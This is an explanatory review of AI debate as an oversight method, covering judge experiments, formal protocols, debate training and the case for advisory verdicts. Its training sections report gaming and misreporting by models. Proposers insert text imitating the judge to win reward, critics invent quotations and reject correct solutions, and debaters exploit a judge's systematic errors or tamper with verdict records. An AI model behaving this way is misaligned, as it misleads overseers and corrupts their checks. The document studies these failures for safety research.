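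Elasky and colleagues' results raise the more specific question of whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment on scientific topics can't answer this, because the researchers assigned the debaters' positions and did not measure how accurate the debaters were.

Because the models could already answer so many of the questions, the researchers also ran versions in which the instructions gave the judge a general belief about the topic, true in half the cases and false in the rest. Average accuracy then started near 50%, as it had for people.

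Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whatever it had been told. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it had been told something true, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had been told something false. Consultancy instead moved both accuracies towards the middle. By contrast, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when it had been told something false, and its overall accuracy by about ten points.

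These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that stuck to a false belief may have failed to recognize the better argument, or may have given more weight to the first instruction.

### Asking more than one judge

The researchers also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three and worked out what each group's majority would have decided. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, or two more groups.

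Discussing the debate in groups of two to four did not make people more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. If a council asks three officers to rule on a debate, it should collect their verdicts separately and count them, because a meeting afterwards would probably make the officers more confident without making them more accurate.

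Panels of models had the same weakness as the groups of copies in the previous section. After reading a debate, three instances of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 49.0% of the time by majority vote and 44.0% of the time when they had to reach a consensus. Instances in the minority changed their answer in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. When consensus wasn't required, instances gave up a correct minority view more often (25.8%) than an incorrect one (17.7%).

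Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed five models with different personas from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels of seven Claude instances. The design can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of using different personas. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference to the final accuracy of any type of panel.

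Having a judge at all can also affect accuracy. In *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026) tested two model advocates arguing about contracts, with and without a model judge. The judge improved accuracy in all three setups in which one model played every role. That is a reason to add a judge to a debate, but the comparison doesn't show that a debate with a judge is more accurate than a single model answering without debate.

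### Judges who already have strong views

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about. Half of the 68 participants accepted mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. They judged 121 factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Two instances of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and each participant could question both between rounds.

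| Judges | Debate: right before → after | Consultancy: right before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges with mainstream views and sceptical judges both gained seven points from debate, so prior beliefs did not stop people from learning. Rahman and colleagues emphasise a 15.2-point improvement for mainstream judges, which is the difference between debate and consultancy at the end. About half of that difference arose because consultancy made those judges less accurate. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

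The consultancy results show that a single adviser can strongly influence judges. When the consultant argued against their answer, only 49.3% of judges who were right kept it, while 74.7% of those who were wrong changed it. Judges resisted false advice more than true advice, but not nearly enough to make a lone adviser safe to rely on. Judges with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

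Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Somebody who says "50%" every time scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than if they had always said "50%", and 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better.

The size of these effects is uncertain for two reasons. A small number of people judged the 448 debates, several each, so the results provide less evidence than 448 separate judges would. The debaters could also cite scientific sources that the judges had not read, which brings back part of the advantage of the hidden text. Neither this experiment nor the one on ten topics included a group that read a neutral summary of the evidence. Some of the benefit may come from learning relevant facts, which wouldn't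 require two sides.

Rahman and colleagues also used model judges with personas based on the participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 69.8% for model judges without a persona and 70.1% for people. But in the later experiment on scientific topics, models with assigned beliefs ended up about as accurate as people. How the instructions describe a belief seems to matter a good deal, and neither result justifies adding a persona to a judge without testing it.

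### What makes a debater persuasive

A debate favours the truth only if the true side is easier to argue well. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined the related question of whether models argue better for what they believe. They used 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. To identify each model's own view, they asked each question five times and then in different words, and discarded questions on which any of the four models was inconsistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

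All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing which view the debater held, it usually preferred the arguments against the debater's own view, rating them clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence. A judge who rewards clarity and the number of examples could therefore favor the side that the debater itself would reject, which is another reason to have the judge check the disputed points.

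The debaters also adapted to their audience. Before some of the debates, the researchers let a model choose its side and described a judge who was likely to disagree with its view. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched without that description. A pipeline meant to get the critic's own view of a claim shouldn't tell the critic which answer the judge or the council would prefer.

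Questions of opinion have no reference answers, so Carro and colleagues could measure which debater won but not which was right. The judge may also have had its own preferences, since it chose the same answer in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing. Some questions probably had a side that was easier to defend, but agreement this high suggests that the arguments often made little difference.

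Style can also influence people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and named the culprit. Rhetorical style shifted their verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The experiment measured how much deliberate use of style sways people, but it doesn't show how often debaters would use it without instructions.

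Noticing the tactic may provide some protection. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and those who wrote about other things, such as motive, 46%. But better judges may be more likely to look at the evidence, so telling people to do so might not produce the same difference. An easy test would be to ask half of the judges to name the deciding piece of evidence before they give a verdict.

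### Questions with no answer key

Every accuracy figure so far comes from questions with two possible answers, one of them known to be correct. Claim (d) doesn't fit that form if the fare cut and the college each caused part of the rise.

In the hidden-text experiments the debaters could see the answer, and on the scientific topics Claude Opus 4.5 had probably learned it in training. On claim (d), neither debater knows the answer, so the one that is right may have no better evidence than the other. If so, the debate gives a judge little basis for telling which one is right.

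Without an answer key, researchers usually rely on expert judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used this approach to test how well models evaluate proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers separately scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and on which the researchers reported strong confidence.

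The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the experts 77% of the time. Almost all the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the best models at general agent tasks.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. It also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. Before filtering and discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Some disagreements were about how well a method would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Rereading the proposal can correct a misreading, but finding out whether a method works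 takes time or an experiment.

*TASTE* did not test debate. The models chose between proposals without reading any arguments about them, whereas the researchers had talked theirs through. The scores are relevant here because they show that a judge's accuracy on factual questions may be a poor guide to its judgement elsewhere. Most of the larger models in the experiment on scientific topics were right at least 85% of the time before reading any debate, but models that are generally much stronger did little better than chance on research proposals.

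A judge who starts near chance has many errors to correct, so a debate could in principle help a great deal. The people who read about scientific topics started near chance and gained about ten points. But they could learn facts from the debaters, and a dispute over which research project is more promising, or which city is a fair comparison for the bus routes, may depend on very few facts. Researchers could test whether debate helps with such disputes by having models debate the 92 pairs in front of a judge and comparing the judge's choices with the experts'. An improvement would show that debate brings judges closer to expert opinion, though not that the experts are right. For claims like (d), a council can get better evidence by recording the judges' verdicts now and comparing them with passenger numbers when the college closes for the summer.

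## The case for binding verdicts from proofs and from training

Most of the experiments on judges used models not trained to debate, and set few rules about what each reply had to achieve. Supporters of debate can fairly object that Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal was different. It described a game whose rules make each reply narrow the dispute, played by models that have learned to play it well. Mathematical proofs and a large training experiment now support that version, and they make the best case for making the verdict binding.

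### Narrowing a dispute to one entry

Suppose bus drivers have recorded their passenger counts on 1,024 handwritten sheets, and nobody has typed them up. The proposer and the critic have both read every sheet, but the proposer gives the total as 61,540 and the critic gives 61,440. A council officer has to rule on the total but has time to read only one sheet.

The officer asks the proposer to split the total in two. The proposer gives 30,700 for the first 512 sheets and 30,840 for the other 512. The critic accepts the first figure but gives 30,740 for the second, so only the second 512 sheets are still in dispute. The proposer splits those in the same way, and the critic again picks the half it disputes. After ten rounds, only sheet 707 is left. The proposer says it records 162 passengers, the critic says 62, and the officer reads it.

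Under these rules, a competent critic can always expose a false total. The officer can check that the two halves add up to the figure above them, so if the total is false, at least one half is false too. The critic can choose a false half each round until only one sheet is left, and the proposer's claim about that sheet will be false. A truthful proposer is safe because every half is true, so the critic's choices can only lead to a correctly reported sheet. Doubling the number of sheets adds one round, so a million sheets would take about 20.

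However, a ruling against the proposer proves more than a ruling in its favor. If sheet 707 shows 62, the proposer's breakdown contains an error, regardless of who found it. If the sheet shows 162, the officer has learned only that this critic failed to find an error, so accepting the total still means trusting that the critic looked properly.

### What an ideal debate can decide

Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual standard for a practical computation. A polynomial-time judge can check some claims without a critic. For example, to show that a bus timetable without clashes exists, the proposer can produce one. Problems of this sort make up the class NP. Nobody knows an equally short way to show that no such timetable exists.

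A judge can decide more questions with a critic than without one. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat an answer as right when the proposer can open with an argument and then, however the critic replies at each turn, keep answering so that the judge finds for the proposer. Board games have the same structure. Two experts can play on from a disputed position while an umpire checks only that the moves are legal and who wins, even though nobody can write out an answer to every line of play.

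If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of such a debate the judge has to read. They counted the bits of the question and the transcript that the judge inspects. In one of their protocols, the proposer writes down the result of every simple step in a computation, and the critic points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge needs at most

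log₂ *s* + 3

bits. For about a million steps that makes 23 bits: 20 for the number of the disputed step, one for its claimed result and two for its inputs. Another of their protocols moves down through the computation level by level, much as the officer did with the sheets.

Their main theorem is that a judge who reads only a logarithmic number of bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, an extension of PSPACE that allows extra information fixed in advance for each input length. There is little room to improve on this. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, and letting the judge choose randomly doesn't help in the PSPACE case.

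The number of bits is a poor measure of the time an officer would need, though. Twenty-three bits are only about as much as three typed letters, but a person would have to understand what the disputed step means before reading them. The count also leaves out the debaters' work. The proposer has to write out a million results, and the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

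Real debaters have limited abilities, so a critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Suppose the proposer defends the claim about the fare cut with a model of passenger behaviour that rests on 200 assumptions. The critic doubts the conclusion because similar cities saw no such result, but every assumption looks reasonable and testing one takes months. If exactly one is false and the critic has to guess which, the proposer wins 199 times out of 200.

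Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can cause it with little effort by splitting an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to solve. Such arguments arose spontaneously in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

*Doubly-efficient debate*, a protocol from 2024, deals with the problem by limiting the honest side's work. An honest debater with modest computing power can always win, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a model that submits a large change to a program would have to document every part fully enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. The protocol gives up much of the benefit of narrowing, which lets everyone skip the parts that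 nobody disputes, and it works for a more limited class of problems.

*Prover–estimator debate* keeps the narrowing and changes who has to find the flaw:

1. The prover, who is the proposer here, splits the claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, who takes the critic's place, gives each smaller claim a probability.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
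4. The two sides repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

The estimator does not have to identify which of the 200 assumptions is false. It can assign slightly low probabilities to many of them, and the prover then has to show that a particular probability is unreasonable. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator using a comparable amount of computation wins on average against a dishonest prover.

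An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend heavily on small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. If an argument has 50 independent steps that must all hold, its conclusion has a probability of about 61% when each step has a probability of 99%, but only about 22% when each step has a probability of 97%. The same change would barely affect the probability of a conclusion that needs only 30 of 50 independent pieces of evidence to hold.

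The protocol rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable, because it can't distinguish that claim from a false one with a similar argument. This bias toward rejection would normally be desirable in a verification pipeline too. For the fare cut, several separate comparisons, by route and by city, are therefore better than one long chain of reasoning.

An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and fixed the error. Guan and Hou ran a first trial of the protocol with trained agents in *When Debate Fails*, using reinforcement learning on long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

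### Which assumptions an ordinary exchange breaks

An ordinary exchange between two prompted models meets few of the conditions in these proofs.

| Result | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What fails between prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal debate | A polynomial-time judge can decide any PSPACE problem | Unlimited computation, best possible play, a judge who applies the rules without error | Computation is limited, and nobody has trained the models to play well |
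| Limited reading | The judge reads a logarithmic number of bits | The same, with exact steps that the critic can point to | Most claims in a report have no agreed list of steps |
| Doubly-efficient debate | An honest side with limited computation can win | A complete argument that a person could check at any point | Models leave steps out |
| Prover–estimator debate | A false claim loses on average | An estimator adapted to the prover, and reliable human judgement at the end | A prompted critic meets each proposer unprepared |
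| The same | A true claim wins | A stable argument, with parts that the prover can solve | Nobody checks whether the argument is stable |

The entry about adapting the estimator comes from how the proof works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first fix the prover's strategy, then construct an estimator to match it by repeatedly playing the prover against itself. A critic that receives its instructions and a claim and answers once has not been matched to the prover in this way.

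Training could teach models to debate well, but a model may not learn a winning strategy even if one exists. Lechner and colleagues treat debate as a learning problem in which the debaters don't know the judge's rule and see only its verdicts. They construct cases where opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters make only a fixed number of mistakes.

They also doubt that the proofs describe the right kind of advantage. A very capable AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest PSPACE problems. It is more likely to surpass people because it has learned facts about the world that they haven't. The disputed part of claim (d) depends on facts of this kind.

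In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) list what else is needed for debate to ensure that training rewards the right behaviour, including guarantees that training explores enough strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Prover–estimator debate is a partial solution to obfuscated arguments.

### A judge who always makes the same mistake

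The human input is the hardest to secure. In the example of the 1,024 sheets, one driver might write the figure 1 so that it looks like a 7. The officer would misread this driver's ten sheets every time and read all the others correctly. On a sheet chosen at random, the officer would be right about 99% of the time.

A proposer who notices that a handwritten 12 looks like 72 can report 72 passengers for that sheet, adding 60 to the total. An honest critic disputes the total and correctly narrows the range ten times, until only that sheet is left. The officer then reads the sheet as 72 and rules for the proposer. Both sides followed the rules, but the officer's 99% accuracy did not prevent the wrong ruling because the proposer had chosen the sheet on which the debate would end.

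Random slips would do much less harm, because rereading the sheet would usually correct them. Repetition can't remove a systematic error, just as adding copies of one model can't, and narrowing can make the error worse by sending the judge straight to it.

The proofs don't rule this out, because they treat human judgement as an oracle, a source whose answers count as correct. An ideal debate therefore reaches the conclusion that follows from the judge's judgements, including the mistaken ones. Stability gives some protection if the errors are small and scattered, but probably not if the judge is badly wrong about one point that a debater can steer the debate towards.

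Errors can also multiply during training. Lechner and colleagues show that, for some problems, a learner makes at most *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least some constant times *d* × *k* mistakes if *k* verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, the long-run error rate settles at the rate of wrong feedback. If *d* were 20 and the constant close to 1, wrong verdicts in 1% of debates could leave the learner wrong in about 20%. These are worst cases, but training pushes a model toward whatever a judge gets wrong.

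### The verdict as a training reward

*Reward hacking* occurs when a model learns to win a judge's approval without doing the task any better. Debate was meant to address this problem. Work on training debaters in 2023 found no significant gain in the judge's accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found one. The debaters in the 2024 study had assigned answers, so half the time they practised defending a wrong one.

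Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original proposal in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts are used to train another.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model whose weights they kept fixed. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The trained model started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

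In the debate condition, one instance of the model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and another, the critic, wrote a critique of it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. The researchers kept the answer key out of this training. They used it to measure progress and to train a separate version that shows what a perfect reward could achieve.

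| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy, held-out problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% | Held up |
| True labels | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the true labels, but that is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the difference by treating several answers to one problem as independent. They put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Without an answer key, a developer can't see the peak and so can't tell when to stop, which makes a method that maintains its accuracy more useful than one that reaches the same level only briefly.

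The transcripts show that without a critic, the proposer learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge kept working through the solution step by step, and its verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

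Slower learning may explain part of that delay. Debate needed a learning rate four times lower to stay stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. A model that learns more slowly also takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But slower learning alone wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

Two further tests favour debate. In the first, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critique then made the judge more reliable, and a rebuttal from the proposer made it more reliable still. The rebuttal did not help the ordinary judge, because the critique alone was enough to keep it reliable.

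In the second, the instructions told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode those instructions, and accuracy recovered to a similar peak. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since an instruction is easier to train away than a habit the model has already learned.

### When the critic learns to mislead the judge

In preliminary runs without a limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge treated length as a sign of substance. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. They think that, with current models and protocols, training by debate will teach the players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. A drawback of the word limits is that a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

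Instructions didn't stop the critic from objecting to correct solutions. One version of the prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm solutions that were right. It often conceded early in training but almost never did later, because training rewarded only rejection. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over ambiguous wording, and it invented quotations when facing the weakened judge. An objection from such a critic carries little information by itself, since the critic would have objected to a correct solution too.

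The critic could have learned to be more useful. In another experiment, the researchers froze the proposer and rewarded the critic for telling right solutions from wrong ones, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change. This is one more reason to consider using the critic's assessment directly when checking claims.

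In a similar but less successful experiment in 2026, Wells, Velja and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on mathematics problems, with the small model Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh language. In the four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. These observations come from a single training run of each kind.

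Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems at the start, and suspect that this led Wells's team to weaken it by limiting its hidden reasoning. Other differences may matter more. Kenton's critic faced a word limit and a more capable judge, although it had the same incentive to reject everything and, in the main experiment, also spoke last.

The two teams' results are also somewhat at odds with a third team's. Gould and colleagues simulated training by picking the best of many attempts, and found that improving the critic along with the proposer added little. In Kenton's preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn gave no advantage over having no critic.

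A proposer can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A right solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training pushes the proposer towards right solutions. But a pipeline that treated the same verdicts as binding would block four out of five right solutions.

This limits what the training results can show about verification. A reward only needs to favour the truth on average over thousands of debates, so single mistakes do little damage unless they all err in the same direction, whereas a binding verdict has to be right about the particular claim. Even at its peak, the model trained with debate got about a quarter of the problems wrong, and every problem had a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues name tasks without checkable answers as the most important open question, since judges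 may find persuasive but unsound arguments much harder to detect there.

### The dispute between Irving and Yudkowsky

Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 proposal, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and persistent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued about scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began by listing their disagreements. Yudkowsky expects that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot achieve superalignment, the task of aligning AI far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

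Both take the danger seriously. Irving told 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews on AI risk, that it is already time to slow AI development. The two disagree about whether methods such as debate could work on systems that surpass their overseers, and the technical literature contains a serious argument for each side.

In Irving's favor, the overseer doesn't have to be as capable as the AI system. Debates end in small questions that must be answered correctly, and exact programs can answer some of them. Research has also made progress on obstacles. Experiments exposed obfuscated arguments in 2020, and five years later a protocol dealt with them under assumptions precise enough for other mathematicians to find and repair a mistake. The protocol rejects what it can't settle, which is the safer way to fail. Kenton's experiment adds evidence that a critic can help a weak judge keep a stronger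 model honest for longer.

In Yudkowsky's favor, the proofs cover only moves inside the debate. A system that plans well enough to win arguments may also find ways to win without arguing, such as tampering with the computer that records the verdict. Lechner and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform as a practical demonstration of how hard it is to keep AI acting in people's interests. Inside the debate, a more capable debater will find more of the judge's systematic errors. If the judge relied on Newtonian physics, an ideal debate about an object moving close to the speed of light would reach the Newtonian answer, and the judge would not notice the error.

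One possible reply is to design protocols in which the judge reports uncertainty instead of ruling whenever a debate leads to questions unlike those on which people are known to be reliable. But this requires recognising such questions from within the debate, and if too many important questions are of this kind, the judge will abstain so often that developers will have a strong incentive to use a less careful protocol.

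The case for binding verdicts depends mainly on whether a judge's errors stay rare and recognisable as the debaters improve. The training experiments give mixed early evidence. Kenton's frozen judge remained reliable against a critic with a word limit, while Wells's judge became unreliable. Neither experiment tested a debater far more capable than its judge, which is the situation Irving and Yudkowsky disagree about.

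## Recording the result as advice and deciding who acts on it

Nobody yet knows whether a judge's errors will stay rare as debaters improve, so anyone who runs a debate today has to decide how much influence the verdict should have. Under advisory fallback, a verdict can make the pipeline more cautious about a claim but never less.

### What a verdict may do

If the judge finds for the critic, the pipeline can lower its confidence in the claim or hold the claim back. If neither side has made its case, the pipeline can request the missing evidence or escalate. If the judge finds for the proposer, the claim stays "unverified", but the debate is still useful because the person who checks the claim next can start with the point in dispute.

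This exact set of rules is an inference from the evidence on debate, but published systems contain parts of it. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) uses debate to check which clauses a model has found in a contract. Debate can change a clause from "absent" to "present" only if a separate verifier, which searches the contract independently, also confirms the clause. On 120 contracts, the full system cut invented clauses from 524 to 287, and the share of real clauses it missed fell slightly, from 15.8% to 14.4%. The number of real clauses with wrong content barely changed, from 642 to 641. This was a single run, and it doesn't separate the effect of the confirmation rule from the rest of the system. The verifier is also a model, so its confirmation can be wrong.

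Other systems let the judge leave a point open. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), a model scores each criticism and each reply, and returns "unresolved" if the scores are too close. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) describes an agent that can accept, investigate or escalate when two other agents disagree. If it investigates, it receives the passage behind the disputed classification and decides again. An advisory pipeline would keep the options to investigate and escalate, and drop the option to accept.

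*CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system that answers questions about financial documents, allows one attempt to repair a claim that its sources don't support. If the repair fails, the claim is marked as having insufficient evidence and goes to a final audit. The one-attempt limit keeps costs predictable.

If one well-supported objection is meant to hold a claim back, the program has to apply that rule before it counts votes. Ji's panel of three does not work this way.

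### Why a win for the proposer is not a pass

An error rate measured on test questions may not apply to the claim at hand. In *From Debate to Decision*, three different models debated multiple-choice questions in eight subjects. When they agreed before the last round, they were right 94.9% of the time in mathematics but only 67.9% of the time in law. A causal claim about buses belongs to neither subject, so the council can't tell which figure is closer to the accuracy it should expect.

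Rerunning the same debate may also change the verdict. Zhang and colleagues instructed a model to defend deliberately wrong answers to 198 science questions and told it that a smaller model would check them. The smaller model accepted 9.1% of the answers. If each run had an independent 9.1% chance of accepting a false claim, the claim would pass at least one of three runs about 25% of the time. Even three favourable runs out of three are not conclusive, because copies of a model can share an error.

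*L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate about legal questions, suggests automating the cases where the models agree unanimously and sending the split ones to experts. On the questions in *From Debate to Decision*, the models ended in unanimous agreement 4,020 times and were wrong in 586 of those cases (14.6%), so automating the unanimous cases would have let all 586 errors through.

The layered scheme that Bąba and Chudziak proposed in October 2026 also gives debate more authority than advisory fallback, because people see only the claims that debate leaves unsettled. Suppose 140 of 1,000 claims go to debate and the debates settle 100 of them. The layered scheme sends the remaining 40 to people, while advisory fallback sends all 140 to a person or a more reliable procedure. The layered scheme saves a lot of work, but nobody outside the debates looks at the 100 settled claims.

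### Turning a disputed point into a test

Often the most useful result of a debate is a question that can be answered without one. Suppose a clerk has typed up the drivers' 1,024 handwritten sheets. The proposer relies on the typed figures, and the critic doubts their accuracy.

The officer can test this using Zhang and colleagues' account of interactive proofs. Before any further discussion, the officer turns the claim into a fixed list of requirements, in this case that each typed entry matches its sheet. The officer then compares randomly chosen entries with the originals. A wrong entry fails the comparison whatever the proposer says about it. The officer can also ask the proposer to explain an entry. The explanation may help the officer decide where to look, but it doesn't count as evidence.

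If 5% of the requirements are false, each random check has a 95% chance of passing. The chance that 60 checks all pass is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046,

or about 4.6%. This is the chance that a list with that many errors would survive the checks. It is not the chance that a list which has survived them is bad, since that also depends on how accurate the clerk usually is.

Random checks detect widespread errors well but often miss a single one. If one of the 1,024 entries were wrong, 60 checks would miss it about 94% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, where breaking any one of them means a conflict. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, 332 random checks have to pass before the risk of accepting a faulty schedule falls to 5%, so it would be quicker to check all 100 requirements once.

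More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the officer wrongly fails one correct entry in a hundred, a perfect list has a 45% chance of failing at least one of 60 checks. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, one failed check ends the review, but a council could have a second person look at the entry first. A review can also end because the officer runs out of time. In either case the claim was "not accepted", which doesn't mean it was shown to be false. The record should say why the review ended.

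Breaking a large check into smaller ones involves the same trade-off. Using assumed rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues compare checking a matrix product by multiplying the matrices in full with checking it by five short random tests. The random tests lower the upper bound on the risk of accepting a wrong product from 6.2% to 3.3%, but raise the upper bound on the risk of rejecting a correct one from 6.2% to 8.9%.

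No list of requirements adds up to the claim that the fare cut caused most of the rise. The debaters can still agree on a figure that would help to settle it. Suppose, as before, that daily trips rose by 6,000, of which 2,000 were on the college's route, and that the new total is 48,200. "Most" then means more than 3,000 trips. A similar city that kept its old fares could show how much growth to expect without a cut. Before anyone looks at that city's figures, the two sides can work out what each result would mean:

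- **Growth below about 3%.** Fewer than 1,000 of the 4,000 extra trips on the other routes would have happened anyway. If nothing else changed on those routes, the fare cut accounts for more than 3,000 trips, even if the college explains the whole increase on its own route.
- **Growth above about 7%.** More than 3,000 of the extra trips would have happened anyway, so the claim fails even if the college brought in nobody.
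- **Growth in between.** The answer depends on how many of the 2,000 extra trips on the college's route were by students, so the council needs those figures too.

Fixing these limits in advance prevents either side from reinterpreting an unwelcome result. The test still assumes that the other city is similar enough, so a person should approve the choice of city before seeing its passenger figures.

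### Prediction sets and what they guarantee

If the debaters give probabilities for the possible answers, past cases can show how far to trust those probabilities. *From Debate to Decision*, which appeared in April 2026, does this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers in place of a single one. A council with 60 settled claims could apply it as follows:

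1. Debate each settled claim for a fixed number of rounds. Average the probabilities that the models give to each answer, and note the average for the answer now known to be right.
2. Sort these 60 averages from highest to lowest. To include the right answer 95% of the time, take the one in position 61 × 0.95, rounded up, which is the 58th. Suppose it is 20%.
3. For a new claim, keep every answer with an average probability of at least 20%. These answers form the *prediction set*.
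4. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them. If none does, a person reviews the whole case.

If the models assign 62% to the fare cut as the main cause, 27% to the college and 11% to neither, the first two answers stay in the set, and the system sends the claim to a person with both. If the models had assigned 85%, 10% and 5%, only the fare cut would remain, and the system would act on it. An advisory pipeline would use only the escalation rule and would leave the claim unverified even when one answer remains.

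The method guarantees that, on average, the set contains the right answer in at least 95% of new cases. This holds even if the models' probabilities are poor, provided that the new cases are like the settled ones and the debate procedure stays the same. It doesn't guarantee that the answer to any particular claim is right, or that sets with only one answer are right 95% of the time. For example, if half of the sets include every possible answer and the other half contain one answer that is right 90% of the time, the overall rate is still 95%. The guarantee applies only to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as one answer remains.

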